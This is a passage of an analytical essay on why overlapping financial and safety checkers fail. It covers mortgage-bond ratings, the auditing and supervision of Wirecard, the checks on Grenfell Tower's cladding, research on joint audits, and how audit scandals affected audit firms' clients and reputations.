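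But the defence is weaker for later dates. Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the rating agency, forecast in October 2006 that house prices would probably fall nationally in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression. The forecast did not predict a fall of 31%, but in a model that Moody's used to rate mortgages to less risky borrowers, house prices rose by about 4% a year on average across its scenarios. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that analysts at Moody's and Standard & Poor's had known for years about riskier loan products and laxer lending.

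Unverified loan data made the ratings too high, and Clayton's results show that the agencies could easily have discovered the problem. The size of the effect is harder to determine. Accurate data would have lowered many grades, but honest borrowers could also default if they lost their jobs and owed more than their houses were worth. Bad data also cannot explain why the agency that Griffin and Tang studied overrode its own model, because the model used the same data.

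A flawed model that all the agencies shared would explain why they failed together. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), found that more than 80% of structured tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. An issuer who collects several ratings has less room to hide an unfavourable one, so the shopping that Skreta and Veldkamp describe is unlikely to account for most of the ratings inflation. But Benmelech and Dlugosz also found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that shopping inflated some ratings.

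However, issuers can influence ratings without hiding any. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they could design a deal that just reached the grade they wanted. If an agency wouldn't give that grade, they could pay it a small fee and go elsewhere. This threat was credible even to Moody's, whose share of CDO ratings fell from over 90% to 60–70% between 2003 and 2004 before recovering. Johnson's account of why the agencies declined Clayton's data is consistent with this influence, as are the large adjustments for the weakest CDOs.

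Payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation, because issuers had also been paying for ratings of ordinary company bonds since the 1970s, and those ratings held up much better. Company bond ratings that changed in the recession of 2000 to 2002 fell by an average of 1.8 steps, compared with 5.6 steps for the structured securities that Moody's downgraded in 2008. The model by Mathis and colleagues, in which rating inflation depends on how much of an agency's income comes from complex products, may explain part of the difference. Company accounts are also audited, and one company's default seldom causes dozens of others to default.

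The hardest ratings to excuse are those Moody's issued after its mass downgrade of July 10, 2007. By then it knew that house prices were falling and that recent loans were going bad unusually early. It then rated another $119 billion of mortgage bonds, 90% of it Aaa, and $51 billion of CDOs, 88% of it Aaa. Moody's had changed its methods somewhat, but the bonds from the second half of 2007 did about as badly as those from the year before.

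## Wirecard and Grenfell Tower

Enron's watchdogs and the agencies that rated mortgage bonds all worked in American finance, so they might have failed together because of something particular to American law or finance. Two European disasters help to test this. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after announcing that €1.9 billion was missing. Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, burned in June 2017 after builders had covered it in combustible cladding, and 72 people died. In both cases a public authority had a legal duty to check. Neither case shows how often such arrangements fail, because inquiries like these are held only after a disaster. But investigators recorded in unusual detail what each checker thought the others were doing.

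### What EY accepted as proof

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It said that partner companies did the processing in countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held money from this business in escrow accounts in Asia. Three partners accounted for most of Wirecard's operating profit from 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*.

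An auditor normally checks a bank balance by asking the bank directly, so that the client never handles the reply. Fortune (2020), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Wirecard's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), instead relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee to verify money at OCBC Bank in Singapore between 2016 and 2018. OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. In 2019 Wirecard said it had moved the money to a bank in the Philippines, and EY said it had seen statements for those accounts.

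An auditor needs to rule out the possibility that a trustee is helping the client to cheat, and the trustee's word can't do that because it is useful evidence only if the trustee is honest. According to this account, EY relied on the client and on someone acting for the client, not on another gatekeeper.

On June 16, 2020, EY told BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, that confirmations of the €1.9 billion were false. A Munich court later voided Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 because they materially overstated its assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forgeries. An investigator for a Bundestag inquiry criticised EY's audits in 2021. In 2023 Germany's audit oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it from accepting new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

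### What KPMG could not confirm

The *Financial Times* had accused Wirecard of inventing customers and revenue. In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another of the four largest audit firms, to investigate.

KPMG wanted to trace payments from merchants through the partners to the escrow accounts. Its *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) says that KPMG never received the transaction data for 2016 to 2018, the partners' contracts with merchants, or the account statements and bank confirmations for the escrow accounts. Wirecard had no database of its own for at least the first two years, and the partners did not cooperate. KPMG eventually got data for December 2019, but warned that one month's data proved nothing about earlier years. Wirecard also delivered some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews, according to Accounting Today's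 *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*. The journalist Geoffrey Smith reported that Wirecard's managers never gave KPMG the declaration of completeness it had requested.

KPMG built on EY's work in places. For the allegations about Singapore, it first reviewed the work of EY and several law firms and decided whether it was good enough. It did not trust EY's work on the partner business in the same way, and said it was "unable to conclusively assess" the reliability of the confirmations EY had received.

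In *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), published on April 28, Wirecard presented KPMG's findings as good news, announcing that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. Five days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard maintained that the disputed revenues had passed verification "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". Appealing to that standard did not answer the doubts, which were about what an ordinary audit had accepted.

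KPMG's work may still have helped. EY reported the false confirmations seven weeks after KPMG listed the records it had not seen. That list presumably made it harder for EY to defend signing another year's accounts on the old evidence, although the timing alone doesn't prove that KPMG's work was decisive.

### BaFin and the enforcement panel

Germany had divided the policing of company accounts between the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, and BaFin. FREP examined accounts first, with the company's consent. BaFin could take over, with legal powers to demand information, if the company disputed FREP's findings or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work. After Wirecard collapsed, the European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to establish what the two bodies had done. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application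 of the Guidelines* (2020) contains contradictory answers from FREP and BaFin.

FREP said it "reaches its limits" when top managers commit fraud. It could question only people the company put forward, and could not ask outsiders whether a document was genuine. Its budget for special examinations was €400,000 in 2018, while KPMG's investigation reportedly cost €10 million. In FREP's view, BaFin knew all this and could have taken over if it expected fraud. BaFin replied that allegations of manipulated accounts gave it no right to take over, and that the law had created FREP partly to deal with such cases.

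FREP and BaFin had discussed fraud at a meeting in October 2015. FREP said they had agreed that the enforcement process was not designed to investigate suspected crimes. BaFin said they had agreed only that it was not designed to investigate them *fully*, and that FREP was still responsible for examining the accounts. For almost five years, each could think of fraud as mainly the other's responsibility.

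BaFin and FREP also relied on the public prosecutor, who had the forensic powers they lacked. But the prosecutor depended on them for information, and both believed that they needed strong grounds before reporting a company. FREP reported suspected fraud only after it had also found an accounting error, so it had to find evidence without the prosecutor's power to question outsiders. BaFin notified the prosecutor on June 18, 2020, two days after hearing from EY.

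In February 2019, BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. Once KPMG had started its own investigation, FREP decided to wait for the results, and BaFin found this reasonable because KPMG had up to 40 people on the case. When KPMG reported, BaFin saw "red flags" but thought they might only indicate bad bookkeeping, since KPMG had not found fraud. FREP observed that KPMG had not concluded that the accounts were wrong. Both bodies took some reassurance from KPMG's failure to find fraud, although KPMG could hardly have reached a firm conclusion either way without the records it had asked for.

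FREP also had a rule of thumb that a dishonest company could exploit. If a company's management ordered a special investigation, FREP did not assume that top managers were involved in fraud. Wirecard's supervisory board had ordered one too, and ESMA understood that this led FREP to consider top-level fraud possible from then on. FREP still kept the examination, although by its own account it was not equipped to carry it out. It never discussed handing the case over, because it thought BaFin was well aware of FREP's limits.

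BaFin could not tell how well FREP was doing. Confidentiality rules restricted what the two could share, and FREP gave only brief updates at quarterly meetings. BaFin first asked for a progress report about 14 months after requesting the examination, when KPMG had already published its report. It had never before asked FREP for a report during an examination. When a company accepted FREP's conclusion, BaFin had no access to FREP's files.

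The investors' group Better Finance (2020) complained that BaFin's only apparent response to the *Financial Times* investigation was legal action against the newspaper. That overlooks BaFin's request to FREP, but BaFin was slow to use what journalists had found. ESMA found that BaFin's accounting team was unaware of relevant articles, and that other teams did not pass on a complaint that should have raised concerns about Wirecard's accounts.

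Clearer duties might not have exposed the fraud much sooner. ESMA's reviewers thought wider powers would have improved the authorities' chances of catching it, but could not say that either body would have gone to the prosecutor before June 2020. Germany ended the two-tier system at the end of 2021 and gave the job to BaFin alone.

### Who had checked the cladding

The fire at Grenfell Tower spread quickly because the new outer panels were thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The insulation boards behind them were combustible too. English building regulations required the outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and official guidance recommended insulation of limited combustibility for a building this tall.

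A public inquiry took evidence from the people responsible and compared it with their contracts, drawings and e-mails. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (2024) sets out what each party believed:

| Party | Its job | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Studio E, the architect | Led the design and specified the materials | Specialists and building control would ensure that the materials met the rules |
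| Harley, the cladding contractor | Designed the cladding in detail and installed it | Studio E had checked the materials in its specification |
| Rydon, the main contractor | Answered to the client for the whole project | The design was already safe, and building control would catch any mistakes |
| Building control, a department of the local council | Approved the plans, inspected the work and certified it | The professionals had satisfied themselves that the materials complied |

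Bruce Sounes, the architect in charge, testified that it was not the architect's role to check drawings against the regulations and that building control was "primarily responsible for confirming compliance", according to Inside Housing. Studio E reviewed Harley's drawings only for "architectural intent", meaning that it checked whether they matched its own preliminary design.

Studio E and Harley relied on each other's judgement of the same insulation. Studio E had specified a board called Celotex FR5000, which Harley replaced with RS5000. Harley's technical manager assumed that Studio E had looked into RS5000, although the brand did not exist when Studio E wrote its specification. When Neil Crawford of Studio E learned of the change, he trusted that Harley had chosen something suitable. The two boards were identical, and neither firm had properly investigated either of them.

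The same thing happened inside each firm. Sounes left the specification largely to junior staff, who did not consider whether the materials were suitable, while two of his colleagues assumed he had checked them. Harley's owner assumed the technical manager had checked them, but the manager had never considered the question.

### An unfinished report and half-read certificates

Exova, the project's fire engineer, gave a provisional opinion in its fire safety strategy that the refurbishment would not make external fire spread worse. It promised to confirm this in a later version of the strategy but never produced one. Its description of the project didn't mention the cladding, and Studio E never asked it whether the materials were suitable.

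Crawford still felt confident about the insulation because Exova knew similar projects, though he had no idea how it might have concluded that the wall complied. Exova's involvement also reassured John Hoban, the building control officer. Rydon thought the strategy was complete, and the minutes of a meeting in April 2014 wrongly recorded it as finished. All of them were relying on an analysis that Exova had not done. The word "provisional" was a scope limit, an explicit statement of what a checker has not examined, but it gave no protection because nobody followed it up.

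People also overlooked the limits of the product certificates. The first page of the panels' certificate, issued by the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, gave them a good rating for how their surface behaved in a fire. Later sections limited this rating to panels with a particular grey-green coating and warned that the certificate alone could not establish how a whole wall would perform. Sounes received the certificate but did not read all of it. Harley's owner had read it in 2008 and not since. Hoban said he had probably looked only at the first page, and the inquiry doubted that he had looked at the certificate at all.

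Stopping at the first page was an easy mistake to make. Paul Hyett, the inquiry's expert on architectural practice, initially thought that a reasonable architect could stop there, and changed his mind only after re-examining the certificate's structure. The manufacturer's literature for RS5000 was similarly easy to misread. The board had passed a fire test as part of one particular wall, and the claim that it suited tall buildings applied only to walls built in exactly the same way.

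### Was it free-riding?

At Enron, investigators could show that the watchdogs had relied on one another, but not that they would have worked harder alone. The evidence of free-riding is stronger for Rydon. In spring 2014 its contracts manager told Sounes that Rydon did not normally hire a fire engineer, because it assumed that others had established the safety of the design before it arrived. Rydon then decided not to appoint one, apparently without telling anyone. The contracts manager also thought that finding defects was building control's job, and described building control as a "resource" that Rydon could rely on because Rydon was paying a fee. When the client's project manager asked Rydon in April 2015 about the fire rating of the cladding, and whether building control had accepted it, Rydon seems to have done nothing.

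Hoban also cut back, visiting the site less often while Harley was installing the cladding and not at all between mid-May and mid-August 2015. He said this was because he was under pressure at work and trusted the professionals. The council had shrunk his department in 2013, and this was his first project to re-clad a residential tower.

Witnesses facing blame at the Grenfell Tower Inquiry had a strong incentive to say they had trusted someone else, and the inquiry rejected several of their claims. But they had little to gain from inventing an assumption that the inquiry would condemn as incompetent, and documents from the time show no sign that anyone had investigated the panels properly.

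Ignorance is a more serious rival explanation. Nobody at Rydon had any real knowledge of the building regulations, and Sounes had not read the guidance on external fire spread. They might have missed the danger even if they had believed nobody else was checking. Studio E, Harley, Rydon and Hoban also all drew confidence from the use of similar cladding on other tall buildings. If designers elsewhere reasoned the same way, each new building made the cladding look safer without anyone testing it again.

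### Unclear duties, deception and the public authority

Deception explains much more about Wirecard than about Grenfell. EY knew that checking the cash was its job, so a clearer division of duties would not have helped. EY needed evidence that had not passed through Wirecard or its trustee. Confusion about duties better explains what happened after February 2019, when two supervisors knew of serious public allegations and neither tried to find out whether top managers were lying.

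The makers of Grenfell's panels and insulation had misled the market, and another volume of the inquiry's report found systematic dishonesty among them. But the project's own paperwork contained enough to raise the alarm. Leadbitter, a building firm, had warned Studio E against combustible insulation as early as January 2013, and anyone who read past the first page of the certificates would have seen their limits.

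The Grenfell contracts also left no gap in responsibility. Rydon had promised the client that the finished building would meet the regulations, Harley had accepted the same duty for the cladding, and Studio E had undertaken to seek compliance in all designs. But the duties overlapped, and people did not know which were theirs. Harley had not read all the terms of its contract, and Studio E's contract with Rydon was unsigned until February 2016, near the end of the work. Rydon never drew up a chart showing who was responsible for what. A rule that names one responsible party would not have been enough by itself, because Rydon's contract already made it responsible for the whole building's compliance. In Germany, by contrast, BaFin and FREP had read the law and disagreed about what it meant.

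In both cases, a public authority's involvement gave the private checkers a reason to do less. Rydon and Studio E expected building control to catch their mistakes, and FREP thought that BaFin could take over. The authorities in turn relied on the private checkers, so at Grenfell the architect and the council each relied on the other. The council also charged for its service, and Hoban said he had accepted an incomplete application because he was trying to "work with" the applicant. The inquiry thought many people in construction saw building control as a service to applicants rather than a way of protecting the public. The resulting pressure resembles that on an auditor paid by the client, even though the checker here was a public official.

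Both authorities had powers that no private checker had. The council could reject the plans, withhold its completion certificate or order the owner to remove dangerous work. BaFin could demand documents from Wirecard and its auditor once it had taken over the examination. But Hoban issued the certificate in July 2016 because he believed the building complied, and BaFin did not step in because it had no substantial doubts about FREP's work. Each authority needed a reason for suspicion before using its powers, but relied on others to carry out the checks most likely to provide that reason.

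## Statistical studies of joint audits

In a joint audit, two firms sign one report. Joint audits are a fairer test of whether a second checker helps than disasters such as Wirecard and Grenfell, because many ordinary companies have had them and researchers can compare these companies with those that have one auditor.

A joint audit is closer to one divided audit with a cross-review than to two complete audits, so comparing joint audits with single audits doesn't quite compare two checks with one. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a review for the Dutch finance ministry by Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland (2021), describes how French audit firms work together. Each firm separately studies the business and assesses where the accounts could go wrong. The two then agree on a plan, divide the detailed tests between them and review each other's work. If one firm counts the stock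 in the warehouses, the other reads its notes on the count.

### The rules in France, Denmark and Sweden

France's 1966 joint audit rule first covered listed companies and large unlisted ones, and since 1984 it has covered every company that prepares accounts for a whole group. Legislators wanted to make it harder for managers to collude with their auditor. Some companies got round the rule by appointing two auditors from the same network. Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013), in *Joint audit*, cite a 1993 report that a fifth of the 100 largest French companies had done this. A revised professional code banned the practice in 1993.

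France also regulates how the two firms divide the work. The regulator presumes the split is balanced if neither firm has more than 60% of the hours and fees. If one has more than 70%, the firms have to justify the split, and the regulator never accepts 90% or more.

Denmark required two auditors for listed and state-owned companies from 1930 until the end of 2004, but let each company decide how the two shared the work. *Joint audit* (Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam, 2016) describes a survey of 126 Danish companies. In over half of them, one firm collected more than 80% of the audit fees. Danish legislators dropped the requirement mainly because of its cost. According to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*, large audit networks tried to get around the rule in both Denmark and France during the 1980s, and the main association of French auditors kept adding rules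 to stop them.

Most Swedish companies can choose whether to have a second auditor, and a large enough minority of shareholders can ask the authorities to appoint one. Enough companies have two auditors for researchers to study joint audits there. In Germany, by contrast, only four listed non-financial companies had joint audits in 2005.

### Measuring audit quality

Researchers can't see the errors that an auditor missed, so they measure other things that ought to vary with the quality of the audit. Each can mislead:

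| Measure | What it is | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Profit not yet received in cash, beyond what a statistical model expects | An unusual but honest business can look suspicious |
| Conservatism | How much faster the accounts reflect bad news than good news | Many things besides the auditor affect it |
| Going-concern opinions | The auditor's warning that the company may not survive | They are rare in small markets, and a nervous auditor may warn about sound companies |
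| Restatements | Later corrections of published accounts | Somebody has to find the error first |
| Fees | What the client pays for the audit | A higher fee may pay for meetings or legal risk instead of more checking |

Most of the studies use abnormal accruals to measure audit quality. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million but took in only $70 million in cash. The other $30 million is accruals, such as sales that customers have not paid for yet. If a model based on similar companies predicts accruals of $22 million, the remaining $8 million is abnormal. Researchers take a large abnormal figure as a sign that managers distorted the reported profit and the auditor let them.

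Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues warn that these models have limited power to detect manipulation. The models may be worst at detecting the most serious frauds. Wirecard claimed to hold cash that did not exist, so by this measure its profits might have looked well supported.

### Denmark after 2005

When Denmark stopped requiring two auditors, researchers could compare companies that kept both with companies that switched to one. Holm and Thinggaard (2018), in *From joint to single audits*, surveyed the finance chiefs of Danish companies and measured abnormal accruals in the year of the change and the two years after. Most finance chiefs thought a single Big Four firm (one of the world's four largest audit firms) did as good a job as a pair. Abnormal accruals did not differ either, whether the pair contained one Big Four firm or two. Lesage and colleagues (2017) studied listed non-financial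 companies from 2002 to 2010 and also found no difference in accruals, although joint audits cost more.

Only 24% of Danish companies kept two auditors in the first year, and by the end of 2010 about 95% had a single auditor. Their preference for one auditor is weak evidence that the second had been useless, because the companies were choosing who would check them. A client may drop an auditor who asks good questions, as well as one who is expensive or difficult to work with.

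A bigger weakness of the Danish studies is that the firm a company dropped may have done little of the checking. If the other firm had been doing four fifths of the work, the studies provide better evidence about losing a minor auditor than about losing a substantial one. Listed companies across the European Union also switched to international accounting standards in 2005, which makes comparisons with earlier years harder.

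Audit fees give some indication of what the second firm had contributed. In *Leaving a joint audit system*, Holm and Thinggaard (2014) found that companies moving to a single auditor paid less only if one of their two auditors had been dominant, and only for a short time. They attributed this to the firms' bargaining positions. A lasting saving would have been better evidence that the second firm had been doing a lot of extra work.

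### Swedish companies that chose two auditors

The most favourable results come from Sweden. Zerni and colleagues (2012) compared companies that had chosen joint audits with others that had not, using about 900 annual observations in one part of the study. According to the summary in *Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Conservatism* (Lobo, Paugam and colleagues, 2013), companies with two auditors had more conservative accounts, smaller abnormal accruals of the kind that raise profit, better credit ratings and a lower estimated risk of bankruptcy. They also paid significantly higher audit fees.

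Self-selection makes these results hard to interpret. A company that pays for a second auditor it doesn't need may have unusually careful managers or watchful shareholders, in which case its accounts might have been just as good with one auditor. Swedish companies were more likely to have two auditors if their board members owned shares or if minority shareholders held a strong stake. Zerni and colleagues adjusted for differences they could measure, but nobody can measure how honest a company's managers are. The credit ratings are also ambiguous, since a rating agency may simply be reassured by a second signature.

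Dijkgraaf and colleagues found only one other study in which joint audits did better than single ones, and it covered 32 Egyptian companies. The rest of the studies they reviewed found no significant effect on quality.

This is fairly good evidence that a second auditor does not greatly change ordinary accounts, but much weaker evidence about fraud. If 2% of companies with one auditor published seriously false accounts, and a second auditor halved that rate, a study of 200 companies of each kind would be expected to find about four cases among those with one auditor and two among those with two. That difference could easily be due to chance, yet halving the number of frauds would be worth a great deal to investors.

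Companies may also get some of the benefit of a second reader without hiring a second firm. *Benefits and Costs of Appointing Joint Audit Engagement Partners* examined listed Finnish and Swedish companies whose audits were led by two partners from the same firm. Quality appeared to be higher without higher fees, mainly when the partners shared an office and the audit was difficult. This arrangement is cheaper than a joint audit, but the second partner uses the same methods as the first and has the same interest in keeping the client.

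### France and its neighbours

Every French company that prepares group accounts has two auditors, so researchers have to compare French joint audits with single audits in other countries. André and colleagues (2016) compared France with Britain and Italy from 2007 to 2011. French companies paid about 40% more for their audits, and their abnormal accruals were no smaller.

*Mandatory joint audit and audit quality*, a study of Europe's largest listed companies, also found similar accruals in France and elsewhere, but it found that French companies may be more likely to narrowly beat an earnings benchmark. This looks suspicious because managers who are about to fall slightly short have a reason to adjust the figures.

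Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, reached a more favourable conclusion using a large sample of European companies. They too found higher fees in France, but concluded that these pay for extra work. The higher fees went with lower audit risk, meaning the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are seriously wrong. Auditors' readiness to issue going-concern opinions also pointed to better audits.

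Both sets of results could be right, because the studies measured different things. A going-concern opinion requires an auditor to give managers unwelcome news, and a second firm might well make that easier without much affecting accruals. The earlier joint audit studies that Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues reviewed had not used going-concern opinions as a measure, mostly because they covered small markets where such warnings are rare.

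However, France also differs from its neighbours in that its auditors serve fixed six-year terms and its rules restrict the consulting work they can do for companies they audit. An auditor with several years left to serve may find it easier to issue an unwelcome warning, whether or not it shares the audit. Biswas and colleagues also drew on newer legislation in other European countries, which should help to separate the effect of joint audits from these other effects. Their study is the main recent evidence for joint audits, but it would be more convincing if the same improvement were found in a country that had changed only the number of auditors.

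### Does a small partner weaken the audit?

The free-riding model in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* predicts that a big firm paired with a small one will produce weaker evidence than two big firms. France is a good place to test this because both kinds of pair work there under the same laws.

*Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) found the order the model predicts. Companies with two Big Four auditors had the smallest profit-raising accruals, then those with one, then those with none. But mixed pairs had better results in Marmousez (2009), Chihi and Mhirsi (2013), and *The Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Audit Quality* (Lobo, Paugam and colleagues, 2017).

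| Study | French sample | Measure | Pair that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues | 261 observations | Profit-raising accruals | Two Big Four firms |
| Marmousez | 177 companies | Conservatism | One Big Four firm and one smaller |
| Chihi and Mhirsi | 891 observations | Abnormal accruals | One Big Four firm and one smaller |
| Lobo and colleagues (2013 version) | Non-financial companies among the 120 largest listed, 2006–2009 | Conservatism and goodwill write-downs | One Big Four firm and one smaller |

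Lobo and colleagues studied goodwill write-downs, where an auditor's willingness to argue matters a lot. Goodwill is the amount a company paid for another business beyond the value of that business's separate assets. If the business does badly, the company has to write the goodwill down, which lowers its profit. Managers can often avoid this by making optimistic forecasts, unless the auditor objects. When performance was poor, companies with a mixed pair of auditors (one Big Four firm and one smaller firm) were more likely to book a write-down than companies with two Big Four auditors, and booked larger ones. Companies with two Big Four auditors also disclosed less when they booked a write-down, while those with mixed pairs did not.

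The proposed explanation is that a big firm with a small partner knows it will take the blame if the audit fails. Two big firms would expect to share the damage, so each would have less reason to confront the client. In 2007, for example, the French market regulator found misstatements in the accounts of the company Marionnaud, which KPMG and a small firm, Cofirec, had audited together. It fined KPMG €100,000 and cleared Cofirec, saying it had "neither the resources nor the ability" to detect the irregularities.

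The free-riding model is consistent with part of this, because in the model a small partner does no harm when the big firm bears the whole cost of a misstatement. But it does not explain why a mixed pair would do better than two big firms. That would require the big firms to differ in how willing they are to object, as well as in how hard they look.

A case at the French media group Vivendi Universal complicates the explanation. In the early 2000s its auditor Arthur Andersen kept quiet about the accounting for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB. The smaller joint auditor, Salustro Reydel, disclosed the irregularity with the support of the market authorities, as supporters of joint audits hope a second auditor will.

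Companies also choose their pairs, and the largest tend to want two Big Four firms. When Lobo and colleagues adjusted for this, their result became stronger. However, the academic experts whom Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted mostly expected two Big Four firms to do the best audits, and expected quality to fall if one partner was very small. The evidence doesn't support the model's prediction for mixed pairs in general, though the prediction may hold for pairs that include a firm too small to audit a large company.

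### How evenly to share the work

French regulators worry that when firms split a joint audit too unevenly, it is effectively an audit by one firm. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, by the current French audit regulator, H2A, repeats an earlier finding that some firms had divided the work unevenly and that the system worked less well as a result.

By contrast, the 2018 French study of how firms divide their work found lower quality and higher fees where the two firms shared the work more evenly. Free-riding, where both firms do too little, could explain the lower quality. So could poor coordination, where both firms may work hard but still miss a problem that lies between their halves of the work. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it inferred quality from the published accounts. An older Danish study found that large companies paid lower fees,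 not higher ones, when the split was even.

Both the regulators and the 2018 study may have a point. If one firm does nearly everything, nobody provides a well-informed second opinion, and if each does half, neither knows the whole company well. A thorough cross-review would help in both cases but would use up much of the time the firms save by dividing the work.

### Mazars and the British proposal

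Mazars, now Forvis Mazars, sells joint audits and is among their best-known advocates. Forvis Mazars' *Joint Audit* says, based on the firm's own experience, that they improve quality. Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* calls the statistical studies "only of limited significance" and then cites the favourable Swedish one. Dijkgraaf and colleagues conclude that joint audits in France probably enabled Mazars to remain a major competitor to the Big Four, so the firm has a large stake in the question.

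The Big Four and the next tier of firms have opposite interests in joint audits. In the European Commission's 2010 consultation on the subject, the Big Four stressed the extra cost, while the next tier stressed quality. The French regulator also told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that joint audits improve quality, but it had never tested this statistically.

Britain came close to adopting a version of the French system. In 2019 its Competition and Markets Authority recommended joint audits for most companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies, with at least one of the two firms from outside the Big Four. ICAEW's *Shared and joint audits* explains that a company could instead appoint a smaller "challenger" firm as its only auditor. The authority mainly wanted more firms to be capable of auditing big companies, which it expected to take at least five years. It hoped competition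 would then improve quality.

Critics objected that the plan for mandatory joint audits lacked evidence. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, saw no clear sign that joint audits had improved quality in France, and an independent review by Donald Brydon declined to consider them as a way to improve audit quality. In 2021 the government rejected mandatory joint audits and proposed "managed shared audits" instead. A challenger firm would audit one or more subsidiaries and be liable only for that work, while the main auditor would sign the group's accounts and be responsible for all of them. The government thought smaller firms could grow more easily without liability for the whole group. Investors would know which firm was responsible, but they would not get a second opinion on the group's accounts.

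## Market data on reputation and competition

Reputation can discipline gatekeepers only if those who fail lose business and the prospect of losing it changes how they behave beforehand. Evidence that they lose business doesn't show that the prospect changed their behavior, since an audit firm might lose a hundred clients over a fraud that the partner in charge never expected anyone to discover. Researchers have studied the loss of business mainly through scandals at audit firms, and the effect on behavior mainly through credit ratings.

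### Andersen's other clients

When an audit firm approves false accounts, investors may doubt the accounts of its other clients and sell shares in those companies. An event study measures that reaction. Researchers pick a window of a few days around the news and estimate how much each share would have moved with the rest of the market. They subtract that estimate from the actual movement to get the abnormal return. If a client's shares fall by 3% when the market's movement would explain a fall of 1%, the abnormal return is −2%.

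On January 10, 2002, Arthur Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents about its audit of Enron. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that Andersen's other clients had significant share-price losses over a three-day window. The average abnormal return was about −2%, according to Huseynzade. Losses were larger for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors now thought less of Andersen's audits. They could not show that clients who bought more consulting from Andersen lost more, a pattern one might expect if investors had been worried about its independence.

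Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, put the losses at $37.1 million for the average client and more than $10 billion for all 284. But they think the price of oil explains these losses better than Andersen's reputation does. Oil fell sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from those of the other large audit firms. To use invented numbers, if oil companies' shares fell by 10%, and these companies made up 30% of Andersen's clients but only 10% of its rivals', Andersen's clients would do 2 percentage points worse on average even if nobody cared who audited them. They also found that oil and the industry mix accounted for the gap between Houston and Andersen's other offices. Evidence from two other Enron-related dates gave little support to the reputation explanation either.

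A sample of 284 companies doesn't solve this problem, because they all went through the same three days. Later dates are no easier to interpret. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) looks at the days around March 14, 2002, when prosecutors charged Andersen. By then, Andersen's clients also had to worry about losing their auditor.

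American share prices may also fall for a reason unrelated to audit quality. Shareholders who lose money through false accounts can sue the auditor, so a rich audit firm gives them a kind of insurance. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) describes two studies of the bankruptcy of Laventhol and Horwath, then the seventh largest American audit firm. Its clients' shares fell at the news, but investors could have been reacting to the firm's lost reputation or to its inability to pay damages. To separate the two explanations, researchers studied countries where auditors face little risk from lawsuits.

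### Scandals in Germany and Japan

German law has long protected auditors from most shareholder claims. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) studied KPMG's German clients after a fraud at ComROAD, a listed company that KPMG audited. The clients had abnormal returns of −3% around news of the scandal, and the losses were larger for companies that probably had a greater need for a good audit. More clients than usual also left KPMG that year. Most were small, recently listed companies much like ComROAD, so KPMG may have been getting rid of its riskiest clients, as Skinner and Srinivasan point out. *Do non-audit service failures impair auditor reputation?* (Friedrich and Quick, 2024) found that KPMG's German audit clients also lost value after scandals in its advisory business, which suggests that investors judge the firm as a whole.

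Japan provides better evidence on whether clients leave. ChuoAoyama was the Japanese affiliate of PwC, one of the Big Four. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, had overstated its income by about $1.9 billion over five years, and ChuoAoyama auditors admitted in court that they had been complicit. Skinner and Srinivasan counted the firm's listed clients as the scandal developed:

| Year to March | What happened | Listed clients |
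|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Kanebo reports that it has found fraud | 471 |
| 2006 | Prosecutors charge ChuoAoyama auditors, who plead guilty | 469 |
| 2007 | The regulator suspends ChuoAoyama for two months, and PwC splits it into two firms | 362 |
| 2008 | PwC closes the larger of the two after a scandal at another client | 75 |

The last two figures cover both successor firms. In the year of the suspension, 23.7% of ChuoAoyama's clients left for a rival, compared with 1.2% at the other big firms. The 23.7% is close to the one fifth assumed in the earlier example, in which an audit firm weighs its reputation against one client's fees.

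Audit partners in Japan sign reports in their own names. None of the companies that moved to a rival in 2006 had the same partner sign its next report, so these clients were not just following their auditors to a new employer. When PwC closed the larger successor firm a year later, between 27% and 54% of that firm's clients kept at least one partner, depending on where they went. Large companies and those with high growth prospects were more likely to leave in 2006. Companies whose president or chairman was a major shareholder were more likely to stay, perhaps because such owners watch the business themselves, or because they don't want a stricter auditor.

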